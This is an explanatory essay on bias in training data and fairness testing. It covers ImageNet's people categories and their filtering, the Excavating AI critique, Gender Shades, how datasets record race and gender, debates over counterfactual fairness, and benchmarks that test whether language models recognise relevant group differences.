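ImageNet's creators took their categories from WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists began compiling at Princeton in 1985. WordNet groups synonyms into sets, one for each concept, and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, so that a coffee table is a kind of table. Because its compilers were describing a language, they included words such as "snob" and "philanthropist" as well as words for objects. The ImageNet team dropped any set whose definition carried a warning such as "offensive" or "slur", but many insults had no warning.

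For each category, the team searched for its words on several search engines, in several languages, and downloaded the results. Search engines at the time relied mostly on captions and tags, and only about one result in ten matched the category. So the team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. A worker saw the name of a category, its definition and a batch of images, and clicked on every image that matched. More than 50,000 workers checked over 160 million images. The team added an image to the dataset once enough workers agreed on it, and required more agreement for categories that were harder to judge.

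This method is sensible for collecting pictures of Burmese cats, but it produced unrepresentative pictures for "Bahamian". The search engines returned the most distinctive pictures, which showed people in traditional costume, and the workers agreed on those, though Bahamians wear such costumes only on special occasions. Yang and colleagues add that people tend to answer yes when asked whether a picture shows a given thing. The procedure tested whether workers would accept a match between a word and a picture, without testing whether a picture could show what the word meant.

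For years this hardly mattered to most users. The full dataset had 2,832 categories of people, but the annual ImageNet competition, which did much to establish modern image recognition, used only 1,000 categories, and just three were of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

### *Excavating AI* and ImageNet Roulette

In September 2019 Kate Crawford, then co-director of the AI Now Institute at New York University, and the artist Trevor Paglen opened an exhibition of training images in Milan. Their accompanying essay, *Excavating AI*, argues that a training set involves political choices at three levels: the overall taxonomy, the individual category and the labelled image.

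They found that ImageNet's taxonomy divided adult bodies into only male and female, and placed an old word for intersex people under "Bisexual", itself a subcategory of "Sensualist". They compare this to the Library of Congress, which filed books on gay life under "Abnormal Sexual Relations" until campaigners had the heading changed in 1972. Other categories included "debtor", "snob" and "kleptomaniac". Assistant professors and associate professors had separate categories, although a promotion doesn't change how a person looks. A pregnant woman asleep in an aeroplane seat was labelled a "snob", and a child in sunglasses was labelled a "failure, loser".

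Crawford and Paglen argue that training a classifier on such labels requires assuming that the concept is stable, that its instances have something in common, and that the common element is visible, so that a program can find it by comparing pixels. These assumptions are roughly true for apples but false for debtors, and Crawford and Paglen connect the mistake to physiognomy, the old pseudoscience of reading character from faces. They conclude that nobody can build training data from a neutral vantage point, and that engineers cannot easily repair the data by changing the demographic mix, removing insulting words or balancing skin tones.

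Crawford and Paglen discuss one such repair by IBM. After critics showed that its facial recognition often failed on darker skin, the company responded with a dataset of almost a million Flickr photographs, chosen for an even spread of skin tone, age, gender and facial structure. The dataset's measurements included facial symmetry and skull shape. Crawford and Paglen object that it turned diversity into a range of body measurements, still allowed only two genders, and mainly served to make surveillance more efficient.

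To let the public see the labels in use, they also made ImageNet Roulette, a website running a neural network that they had trained only on the people categories. Users uploaded photographs, and the network labelled each face the program found. *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images* (Ruiz, 2019) reported that white users mostly got wildly wrong occupations, while people of colour reported racist slurs. One Black user wrote that the site returned only words for his race, whatever picture he tried. Another user submitted pictures of two American presidential candidates, and the site labelled Andrew Yang "Buddhist" and Joe Biden "grinner", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Art Project Shows Racial Biases in Artificial Intelligence System*.

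Peter Skomoroch, an investor and former principal data scientist at LinkedIn, called the site "junk science" and said its makers had deliberately broken the demonstration for shock value. Johnson (2019), in *Everyday people*, made the related point that ImageNet was mainly used for recognizing objects, and that Roulette was an art project with its own code and its own possible biases. These are fair objections to anyone who took the site as a sample of commercial AI. A classifier trained only on these categories has to choose one of them for every face, however poor the fit, and Crawford and Paglen did not show that any company's product worked like that. But they called the site a provocation, and it was good evidence for their narrower claim about the dataset, because it showed what a network did with labels that had been available for ten years.

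### A mistaken example, and a problem of consent

A more damaging objection came from someone whose photographs were on the gallery walls. Crawford and Paglen had explained how a training set works using JAFFE, a set of photographs of ten Japanese women posing facial expressions. They wrote that it was meant to help machines recognize emotions, and that it implied a fixed relationship between a woman's expression and what she truly felt.

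Michael Lyons made JAFFE with two psychologists in 1996. Lyons (2021), in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, explains that they wanted to test a mathematical model of human vision and did not train a classifier for the study. Sixty Japanese women rated each photograph on a five-point scale for each of six expressions, and the researchers compared these ratings with the model. The images come with a written warning that expressions are always mixtures and that the label records only the expression the volunteer was asked to pose. The ratings support this, since fear received the highest average rating in only 25% of the photographs in which volunteers posed it.

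So the makers of JAFFE did not hold the beliefs that the essay found in it, though some of its later users may have. Other researchers adopted the set as a standard test for programs that classify expressions, and by 2007 Lyons was publicly warning them that classifying expressions is a different problem from recognizing emotions. Assumptions can enter when people reuse a dataset, so a critic who looks only at its labels and folders can mistakenly blame its makers for assumptions that its users introduced.

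Lyons (2020), in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, had already objected that Crawford and Paglen use "training set" for two very different kinds of dataset. Researchers make constructed datasets by photographing volunteers in a laboratory, with their consent to stated uses, and scraped ones by collecting images in bulk from the internet. ImageNet is scraped, and nobody asked the people in it for consent. The women in JAFFE, a constructed dataset, had consented only to non-commercial scientific research. Crawford and Paglen exhibited the women's faces in Milan and at a fashion event in Paris without asking them. Visitors' photographs of the display spread online, and Getty Images offered one volunteer's face for sale until Lyons had it taken down. Crawford had said in an interview that people who recognized themselves could have their picture removed. Lyons replies that consent is meaningful only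 if it is obtained beforehand.

Lyons is an interested party and says so. Still, the journal that republished the essay in 2021 gave way on part of this. Its editor removed a figure because of concerns about copyright and consent, along with the sentence about JAFFE's purpose, according to Crawford and Paglen's *Correction to: Excavating AI* (2021). None of this rescues "snob" as a label for a sleeping passenger, and Lyons writes that he sympathizes with the essay's general aims. What it damages is the claim to have found one pattern of assumptions running through all training sets. (Later historians of datasets work from papers and records as well as from labels.)

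### Three steps of repair

The clean-up of ImageNet began before Roulette, although news reports at the time presented it as a result of the site. In a post of 17 September 2019, just after the site went viral, Yang and colleagues explained that they had started a year earlier, disabled downloads of the full dataset in January and submitted their paper in August. The two groups had also been in contact, as Crawford and Paglen's essay thanks Olga Russakovsky, a co-author of the paper, for her comments.

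The repair began with offensive labels. Twelve graduate students from the researchers' department, from four countries, reviewed the 2,832 names and definitions. They marked a category "offensive" if it was a slur or an obscenity, and "sensitive" if it could offend when misapplied. Sensitive categories included nationality, religion, sexual orientation and any word the students would not want applied to themselves, such as "thief" or "underling". Their instructions were to mark a category unsafe if they could think of any reason against it, and the spreadsheet listed every category as "offensive" until a student changed it. The process deliberately favored removal, because researchers lose very little when a harmless category is removed. The students flagged 1,593 categories. By Ruiz's count, 438 were offensive and 1,155 were sensitive, including "orphan", "Zen Buddhist" and "Anglo-Saxon".

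Yang and colleagues then asked whether a photograph could show each of the 1,239 remaining categories. They used imageability, a measure from psycholinguistics of how easily a word brings a picture to mind. Crowdworkers rated each category from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy), and the researchers threw out the ratings of workers who did badly on control questions such as "skier", which should get a 5, and "agnostic", which should get a 1. "Hobbyist" averaged 1.20, "bookworm" 3.77 and "cashier" 4.20. With the cut-off at 4, only 158 categories passed.

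| | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| People categories at the start | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Judged unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Judged safe but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Left | 158 | 133,697 |

They also trained a classifier on 143 of the safe categories to see whether imageable ones are easier to recognize. They were slightly easier. The classifier was right 63.8% of the time on categories that passed the cut-off and 53.0% on the others. One exception was "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times. It scored only 2.5 for imageability, yet the classifier recognized it 89% of the time. Many of the pictures showed ancient artefacts, some with no person in them, and these were easy to tell apart from photographs of living people. The classifier had learned what search engines return for a word, much as the retailer's screen learned what managers write in reviews,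 so high accuracy doesn't prove that a category makes sense.

The last step dealt with who appears in the pictures. Crowdworkers recorded the apparent gender, skin colour and age of people in 13,900 images, 100 from each of the 139 remaining categories that had enough images. On average, they labelled skin colour as "dark" in only 6.2% of a category's images. The figure was 66.4% for "rapper" and 51.9% for "first lady", the latter because most of the photographs in that category were of Michelle Obama.

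Yang and colleagues proposed an online tool that would rebalance a category by leaving out pictures from the larger groups. Users would choose the target, such as equal numbers or the proportions in a census. To stop anyone from working out how the crowdworkers had labelled a missing picture, the tool would also drop a tenth of the smallest group. If a category had 1,000 images and the average 6.2% were labelled dark, balancing it equally by skin colour would keep about 56 of those 62 images and match them with 56 light and 56 medium ones, leaving 168 images. The researchers ruled out balancing gender at the same time because too few images would remain to be useful. They estimated that the tool could balance 131 categories by gender, 117 by skin colour and 81 by age.

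### Where the repairers saw its limits

Yang and colleagues write that "safe" means only that a label is not offensive, not that inferring it from a picture is possible, useful or ethical. They can imagine good reasons for making such inferences, such as spotting swimmers to keep them from drowning, but want people to judge each application separately. They expect what counts as offensive to change over time, and they invited the public to report more offensive categories.

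They also concede that imageability measures the wrong thing. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0 and "sister" 4.6 because people who have one can easily picture her, although a photograph of somebody's daughter need show only a female person. Unfamiliar words scored low, with "cotter", a Scottish peasant, at 1.70 and "peasant" at 3.36. The pictures in a category that passed can also mislead, since nearly all the mothers are holding children and nearly all the beekeepers are with bees.

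The demographic survey put them in an awkward position. The instructions for the twelve students had given "Woman" as an example of a label too sensitive to keep, and now crowdworkers were marking people as male, female or unsure. The researchers' defence is that nobody can show that a group is underrepresented without some such count. They asked about perceived gender rather than identity, and they decided not to publish the annotations, since a wrong one could distress the person in the photograph. That decision had a price, which they acknowledge. Without the annotations, outsiders cannot use the dataset to compare a model's error rates between groups. (The choice of categories for such comparisons is a dispute of its own.)

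Crawford and Paglen responded to the clean-up by applauding the team for "taking the first step" and announcing that Roulette had served its purpose and would close on 27 September. But they doubted how far "technical de-biasing" of this kind would resolve the deeper issues. Ruiz reports that they wanted a reassessment of how people train AI, whom it harms, and "the inbuilt politics of these 'ways of seeing'".

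### What remained in the filtered version

The team released the filtered dataset, with 19,167 categories, in March 2021. Luccioni and Crawford (2024) assessed the results of the filtering in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*. They call it an important effort and list what they found in the 158 remaining people categories.

Some problems came from careless work. Two categories were called "captain" and two were called "runner", and the "sleeper" and "zookeeper" categories included pictures of animals. Many pictures in the old dataset had more than one label, so deleting a category did not always delete its pictures. Luccioni and Crawford counted 25,593 images from deleted categories that remained under other labels. Some of these labels were harmless, such as "singer" for a picture from "songstress", but some women from "cover girl" were now labelled "G-string".

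The pictures themselves also had problems. The category "model" consisted almost entirely of sexualized images of women, many of them pornographic. "Sleeper" included people whom strangers had photographed on trains and in parks, and "birth" included close-ups of women in labour. Thousands of people, including children, were identifiable, and none had consented.

Luccioni and Crawford use these findings to criticize the idea of safety. They write that the paper on the repair never defines the term, so nobody can tell for whom the images are supposed to be safe. Their criticism is partly unfair, because they say the twelve students assessed images and cut the categories to 158. The students assessed only names and definitions, and their review left 1,239 categories. Correcting this strengthens the underlying complaint, though, because reviewers who see only words will pass an inoffensive one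 like "Sleeper" whatever images the category contains.

Luccioni and Crawford's criticism of imageability begins with labels such as "stranger", "friend" and "grandma", which describe a relation to someone who is usually not in the photograph. "A stranger to whom?" they ask. Yang and colleagues had noticed the same problem with "daughter" and treated it as an error in the measure. Luccioni and Crawford see it as the natural result of automated essentialism, a term they take from earlier work by Scheuerman and colleagues. The term refers to labelling people's identity from images without their consent, as though identity were a fixed, visible property that a central authority could determine. On this view, a better measure of imageability would not help, because a person's identity depends on relationships, circumstances and their own account of themselves, which a photograph does not contain.

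The objection to essentialism is convincing for "stranger" and for most of the 2,674 deleted categories, but it is much weaker for "scuba diver". A program that finds scuba divers only has to find people in diving gear, and its users need not believe that diving is part of anyone's essence. Yang and colleagues wondered whether "basketball player" would be better as "person interacting with a basketball", which describes something in the picture without saying who the person is. Such a change would answer much of the objection to essentialism, but it would not address consent.

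### Deleting a label and balancing its pictures

A dataset can be perfectly balanced by demographic group even if every category in it is an insult. If the team had only rebalanced the images, the category "debtor" would contain as many women as men, or equal numbers of light-, medium- and dark-skinned people. A classifier trained on it might stop using skin colour as a sign of debt, but it would still use clothes, posture and background, because training favours any feature that separates these photographs from the rest.

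Unlike balancing, deleting a category guarantees that the classifier will never assign it, because a classifier of this type can answer only with categories from its training list. If Roulette had used the filtered list, it could not have labelled any user a debtor, whatever their photograph looked like. Deletion also settles whether anyone should be making this prediction, which a fairness metric doesn't address. In the hiring example, the retailer would do the equivalent by dropping the "qualified" label altogether.

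But deleting categories does not change who appears in the ones that remain. Luccioni and Crawford found that "legal representative" contained only men in business suits. Balancing is the obvious remedy, but it requires some images of women. The balancing tool does not seem to have reached any users. ImageNet's announcement of the 2021 version mentions the filtering and a separate effort to blur faces, but no rebalancing, and in August 2026 Yang and colleagues' project page offered only the paper. Shortening the list also does not end the practice of labelling people, because a program that has learned only 158 kinds of person will still assign one of them to every face it gets.

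Both camps saw a drawback to deleting the data. Wired (2019) reported the objection that taking it offline makes its biases harder to reproduce and study, even though copies are already on servers everywhere. Crawford and Paglen agreed, and the journal version of *Excavating AI* (2021) notes that they had made their own backup before most of the images disappeared.

### The version people use

Model builders used the copies more than the official release. Luccioni and Crawford checked the training data of 65 models in timm, a widely used library of image models that anyone can download. One model used the filtered version, 24 used the withdrawn 2011 version, 38 used unofficial variants that Google or Microsoft had made from the 2011 version, and two used a smaller version made by outside researchers. Many of these models were older than the filtered version, so a fairer count includes only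 the 20 that came after it, and only one of those used it.

That is a poor result for the repair, though it is hard to say how much harm follows. Developers mostly use the full ImageNet for pretraining, a first round of general learning, and then train the model further for another task with its own labels. A user of the finished product would probably never see the word "debtor". Neither Yang and colleagues nor Luccioni and Crawford compared models trained on the two versions, so neither tested whether the old categories affect what a model learns. Luccioni and Crawford also note that they could not see what companies use in private.

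Little has changed in the people categories since then. Recent work has gone into the 1,000 competition categories, which the filtering never touched. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2025) catalogue wrong labels, overlapping definitions and duplicate images in those categories in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, and their Visual Recognition Group in Prague has relabelled the images that researchers use for testing. ImageNet's website lists no publication newer than the paper on filtering. Meanwhile, the 2011 version, with all 21,841 categories, is available to anyone who accepts the terms of access on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Its page, *imagenet-22k-wds*, carries a warning that a newer release leaves out close to 3,000 categories containing people, some of them offensive. In March 2026 the page showed 2,548 downloads over the previous month.

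## Race and gender as variables in fairness tests

ImageNet's maintainers needed someone to mark which people in its photographs were women before they could find out whether women were underrepresented. Group fairness metrics such as demographic parity and equalized odds all compare one group with another, so they also need data that records each person's group. Their results therefore depend on which categories someone chose and how people were assigned to them, whether by the person concerned, a clerk, a crowdworker or another program.

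Suppose an office door opens when software recognizes an employee's face. The software fails for 5 of 100 women, 5 of 100 men and 8 of 10 non-binary people. The personnel database offers only two genders, and a clerk has entered five of the non-binary employees as women and five as men. If four of the eight failures fall in each half, the test gives these results:

| Recorded gender | Employees | Failures | Failure rate |
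|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 105 | 9 | 8.6% |
| Men | 105 | 9 | 8.6% |

The rates are equal, so the door passes the fairness test and bias mitigation has no gap to reduce, although the door locks out most of one group. If the clerk had entered all ten as women, the rates would be 13 in 110 (11.8%) for women and 5 in 100 for men, and the engineers would look for a problem with women's faces, even though the door and the employees would be the same.

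Fairness in software engineering is still usually defined by comparing outcomes. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) examined 45 literature reviews from that field, and all 45 defined fairness by how a system distributes its results.

### Gender Shades

Choosing the column more carefully can reveal a great deal. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify a person's gender from a photograph. In two existing collections of test photographs, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden.

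The researchers recorded skin type instead of race because people within one racial category can look very different, and the categories vary between countries and over time. They used a six-point scale that dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. A dermatologist made the final decisions on skin type, and the researchers then combined the six types into "lighter" and "darker". The table shows the percentage of each group that each program misclassified.

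| | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A test by skin type alone would have shown that Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% for darker-skinned people, far above the rate for the men and less than half the rate for the women. Poor photographs do not explain the gap. Portraits from the European parliaments tended to be sharper, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison using only South African members, whose portraits were of consistent quality. In that group, Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and nobody else.

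Skin type suited this purpose better than race, but it also has a history. The scale used to classify it leans towards light skin, and three of its six types can apply to people whom others see as white.

All three companies updated their programs within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) then repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, and the overall rate by between 5.7 and 8.3 points. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, and found error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women. This pattern suggests that public criticism made a difference, though a comparison of three companies with two others is not strong evidence of the cause. Even so, an ordinary bias audit led to a large improvement in commercial products.

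### The two gender labels

Buolamwini and Gebru replaced race with skin type, a more precise measure, but kept the labels "male" and "female" because the programs they tested returned only those two labels. They called this view of gender "reductionist" and noted that it did not address transgender identities. The companies did not explain whether their labels referred to gender identity or biological sex. The researchers judged the gender of the people in the portraits from their names, titles such as Mr and Ms, and appearance.

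Other researchers objected to the labels themselves. In *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), Os Keyes reviewed research on automatic gender recognition and found that nearly all of it treated gender as binary, and most of it as fixed and readable from the body. Keyes argued that programs built on those assumptions would harm transgender people in particular. In *How Computers See Gender* (2019), Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker tested commercial services on photographs from people who had described their own gender in hashtags. The services were less accurate for transgender people than for others, and they misclassified every non-binary person because they had no non-binary label.

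That last result would not change even if the program were perfectly accurate for every group in Gender Shades. Adding a third label would not help much either, because the program would still have to guess a person's gender from hair, clothes and make-up.

In 2020, Google's image-labelling service for developers replaced the labels "man" and "woman" with "person". In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire the features of its face service that inferred gender, age and emotional state. Removing a label ends misclassification under it for everyone, as deleting a category did in ImageNet. But a service that no longer infers gender may still recognize some groups' faces less reliably than others', and testers can detect this only if they know who belongs to which group.

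### How records define race

Race is hard to record consistently. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) examines how fairness research uses it. The paper begins with ProPublica's 2016 investigation of software for predicting reoffending, which became the field's standard example. The data came from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, and listed each defendant as Black, White, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or Other. When Hanna and colleagues asked one of the journalists how the county had assigned these categories, he said he did not know. Some police forces ask people their race, some copy it from other state records, and some leave it to an officer's judgement. The same person's recorded race can differ between records within one jurisdiction.

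The official categories have changed as well. Until 1960, interviewers for the American census decided each person's race, and from then on people identified their own. A federal directive of 1977 set the five groups that government agencies and many companies then adopted. A revision in 1997 made "Hispanic" an ethnicity and let people choose more than one race. Hanna and colleagues conclude that race is a social construct, shaped by institutions and political struggles, and that it has real effects on people's lives. "Race" in a dataset can mean any of several things, which they set out in a table adapted from the sociologist Wendy Roth. This is a shortened version:

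| Kind of measure | How researchers record it | What it may suit |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | An open question | Voting, social networks |
| Self-classification | A box on a form | Population change, rates of disease |
| Observed race | Another person's judgement | Discrimination, criminal justice |
| Reflected race | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair, facial features | Discrimination, health care |

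An audit that uses the wrong measure of race can underestimate discrimination. Suppose a retailer's managers give good reviews to 60% of the employees they see as white and 40% of those they see as Black. The auditors know only the race each employee ticked on a form. Of 100 who ticked "Black", managers see 80 as Black and 20 as white, and of 100 who ticked "white", they see 90 as white and 10 as Black. The auditors will find good reviews for 44% of the first group and 58% of the second, a gap of 14 points, although the gap by perceived race is 20.

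Hanna and colleagues cite evidence from social surveys that this matters, but they did not test how much it matters for any AI system. Howell and Emerson compared how well five measures of race predict inequality and got different results from each. Saperstein and Penner found that people who lose a job or go to prison may become more likely to describe themselves as members of a darker group, while those whose position improves may become more likely to choose a lighter one. If so, race is partly a result of the inequality that a fairness test uses it to explain.

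Hanna and colleagues also object to the symmetry of demographic parity. Swapping groups a and b leaves its formula unchanged, so it treats a gap that harms a long-oppressed group exactly like one that harms a dominant group. Their objection draws on critical race theory, a body of scholarship on how laws and institutions produce racial inequality, and on public health, where researchers increasingly study the effects of racism instead of the effects of race. They recommend starting from the views of the people a system affects, and comparing groups only after looking at how institutions behaved. They point to a study of 13 American jurisdictions with predictive policing. In nine of them, the systems used data that police had produced while the jurisdiction was under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices, a problem that was visible without a fairness metric.

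For audits, they make the more modest recommendation that auditors explain where their categories came from, collect more than one measure of race where possible, and choose the measure that fits the harm being studied. They praise Gender Shades for focusing on appearance when testing a program whose only input is appearance, but note that it did not rethink gender in the same way.

### Changing one person's group

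Some fairness tests compare a person with a hypothetical version of the same person. Kusner and colleagues proposed the best-known one in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). A decision is fair, on this definition, if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. If X stands for everything else known about someone in group a, the condition is

P(Ŷ(a) = 1 | X = x, G = a) = P(Ŷ(b) = 1 | X = x, G = a)

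where Ŷ(b) is the decision the same person would have received as a member of group b. Nobody can observe that decision, so engineers calculate it from a causal model, which is a diagram of causes and effects with an equation for each variable. They keep the person's background circumstances, set G to b, and recalculate everything that G affects.

The usual teaching example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. This gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it disappeared within departments. In a simplified version, suppose mathematics admits 60% of its applicants and history 20%, whatever their sex. If 75 men apply to mathematics and 25 to history, while 25 women apply to mathematics and 75 to history, the university admits 50 men and 30 women.

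The causal model has an arrow from sex to department, one from department to admission, and one directly from sex to admission. To find the direct effect of sex, the modeller changes an applicant's sex but holds the department fixed. In this example, the direct effect is zero. To find the total effect, the modeller lets the choice of department change as well, which gives a gap of 20 points. Judea Pearl, who developed much of this method, proposed treating the direct effect as intentional discrimination. Other researchers treat different paths in the diagram as unfair.

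All these calculations rely on modularity, the assumption that each mechanism in the diagram could change without altering the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that this assumption is false for sex and race.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann start with religion, where a causal diagram might show being Catholic as a cause of going to Mass and believing in papal infallibility. We can imagine one Catholic who stops going to Mass. But if every Catholic went to a Jewish service on Saturdays instead, modularity would imply that "Catholic" still meant what it means now and still had all its other effects. They think this is absurd because Mass and the Pope are part of what Catholicism is. The relation is constitutive rather than causal, just as hydrogen and oxygen atoms make up water but don't cause it.

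They make the same claim about sex. When they write that "math is a male-y thing", they mean that more men than women apply to study it and that people associate it with men. They argue that such patterns are part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman. So a modeller who changes an applicant's sex but keeps those patterns, or removes the patterns but keeps the sex, has no clear idea of what they are changing.

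Hu and Kohler-Hausmann then turn to morality, with the example of an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it differs from sex discrimination because earlobes have no wider social meaning. If sex were only a bodily trait, rejecting women would be wrong in the same limited way. Rejecting women is discrimination because of the social practices that give sex its meaning, which the causal model treats as separate variables and then subtracts. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann therefore want researchers to map what constitutes a category first, and then debate which ways of acting on it are wrong. They don't offer a metric, and they say the debate would still need a moral theory.

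### How far the argument reaches

The argument affects some counterfactual tests much more than others. An engineer can run a CV through the retailer's screen twice, once with the name Greg and once with the name Jamal, and compare the scores. This requires no theory of race. The result shows how the software responds to a name, and people can then argue about what that implies. Counterfactual fairness is harder to test because the modeller must work out what school Greg would have attended, and what jobs and reviews he would have had, if he had been Black. If schools and neighbourhoods are part of what race is, the modeller cannot determine from the data which version of his life is the right one.

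In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers CVs with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more calls for interview than those with Black-sounding names. As Hanna and colleagues report, Kohler-Hausmann denies that such studies isolate the effect of race. She does agree that they can sometimes be evidence of discrimination as she understands it. A theory that made them irrelevant to racial discrimination would be hard to accept.

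The argument also depends on a strong form of social constructionism. Someone who thinks race consists only of ancestry and appearance can treat schooling as an effect of race and keep the causal model. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say a full defence of their view is beyond the scope of their paper, and they rely on the claim that race and sex must be more than traits for discrimination to matter as it does. A critic could answer that social practices explain why discrimination on a trait is so harmful without being part of the trait.

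Causal modellers have replied in several ways. Kusner and colleagues suggested that an experiment with names changes one aspect of race, such as how others perceive it. Greiner and Rubin had earlier proposed studying the perception of race instead of race itself, and Weinberger later proposed studying signals of race. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues find these replies inadequate in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025). If names and schools help make up race, they also help make up the perception of race, so the same problem arises.

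Mossé and colleagues accept the constructionist premise and still defend causal models. The mistake, in their view, is to put a category and its components in the same diagram. They use the example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. Nobody can change an object from red to blue while keeping it crimson, so an arrow from "red" to "crimson" makes no sense. But one diagram can show the effect of shades on pecking and another the effect of colours. The two agree if a change from any red shade to any blue shade has the same effect on the bird. Race, they propose, is related to names, schools and neighbourhoods as red is to its shades. A CV experiment then measures the effect of race if

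P(call | do(race 1)) − P(call | do(race 2)) = P(call | do(CV 1)) − P(call | do(CV 2))

where "do" means that somebody sets the value, as an experimenter does.

Experiments can partly settle whether the equation holds. Changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university, may affect the number of calls differently from changing "Greg" to "Jamal". If the effects differ a lot, somebody must decide how to combine them, or whether "race" is useful as a single cause at all.

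Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that some of the choices are moral or legal. They discuss *Bostock*, a 2020 US Supreme Court case in which an employer had fired a gay man. The majority reasoned that the employer would not have fired a woman who was attracted to men, so this was sex discrimination. The dissenters replied that the proper comparison was with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both sides changed the employee's sex but disagreed about what to hold fixed, and they could not have settled this with a causal diagram. Mossé and colleagues' reply answers the charge that causal models are incoherent, but it also grants much of what Hu and Kohler-Hausmann wanted, since modellers have to state what makes up a category before they test for discrimination.

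*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) avoids modularity by using "backtracking" counterfactuals. This method keeps the causal laws fixed and works out what earlier circumstances would have had to differ for the person to be in the other group. Researchers who accept race as a cause still face other technical problems. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) shows that a common type of causal model often cannot give the correct counterfactuals, which undermines several fairness methods that rely on it.

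### Why testers still need categories

One response to these difficulties would be to stop recording race and gender. The main argument against this is that discrimination would continue and become harder to see. In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) are wary of collecting more personal data, but they give an example of the harm caused by missing data. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the American federal health agency asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but many states and local authorities left it out. The particular danger to Black, Indigenous and Latinx communities therefore stayed largely hidden until the data improved.

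Similarly, the faulty office door passes its test until somebody records the ten non-binary employees separately. The usual 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 44% to 97% for 8 failures in 10, and from about 2% to 11% for 5 in 100. Ten people are too few to estimate the small group's rate precisely, but enough to show that it is higher.

Hanna and colleagues also want to keep race as a variable, despite their criticism. Benthall and Haynes propose having a program find "race-like" groups from patterns such as housing segregation, to avoid repeating the official categories. Hanna and colleagues object that people sort one another by race whether or not a dataset includes race, and that readers would interpret the new groups as races anyway.

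Andrus and Villeneuve compare three ways for testers to get demographic information. Asking people directly is probably the most accurate and gives them the most control, but many will not answer. Paying others to label people gives more complete data but with more mistakes, and some characteristics, such as sexuality, cannot be determined from a photograph. Statistical guesses are the cheapest and least accurate method, yet companies use them widely, partly because the law in many areas forbids asking people about a characteristic but allows companies to infer it when testing for discrimination. Accuracy also depends on the purpose of the test. If a guard turns people away because of how they look, a stranger's judgement of their race may be more useful than the race they would report.

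Each method has risks for the people it describes. A list of non-binary employees would reveal the faulty door, but a hostile manager could also use it to find those employees. Andrus and Villeneuve want organizations to deal with such risks before collecting the data, and they consider how the affected communities could share control of it.

### Models that ignore real differences

Even with good categories, equal treatment is not always the right result. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward a model for treating groups identically. A model that ignores race and gender can get a perfect score on those tests. But American law requires only men to register for the draft, and an employer who bans hats may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. Wang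 and colleagues cite Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis, as a well-known case of a system that ignored a relevant difference.

They wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set the right answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Four sets concern facts, such as which religious groups have grounds for asylum from a given country. The other four concern values, such as which of two stereotyped assumptions would do more harm. The researchers used two scores:

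difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions where none is called for)

Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of the 1,000 questions that require a distinction between groups, and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the 1,000 that don't. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000, or 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75. Random guessing would score one third on both.

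Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o did best on two popular fairness benchmarks, scoring between 0.95 and 1, but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. These scores are a poor guide to current models because the models tested are now old. The review of benchmarks matters more, because developers who train models to do well on such tests reward them for ignoring differences between groups.

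The researchers also gave three of the larger models four different instructions to avoid bias. Instructions of this sort reduced stereotyped guesses when a question hinted at someone's group, but here they lowered difference awareness in nearly every case, most of all on questions about values. Models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation then said that neither sex was. The one exception was asylum, where the instructions may have made models more likely to choose one group rather than refuse both.

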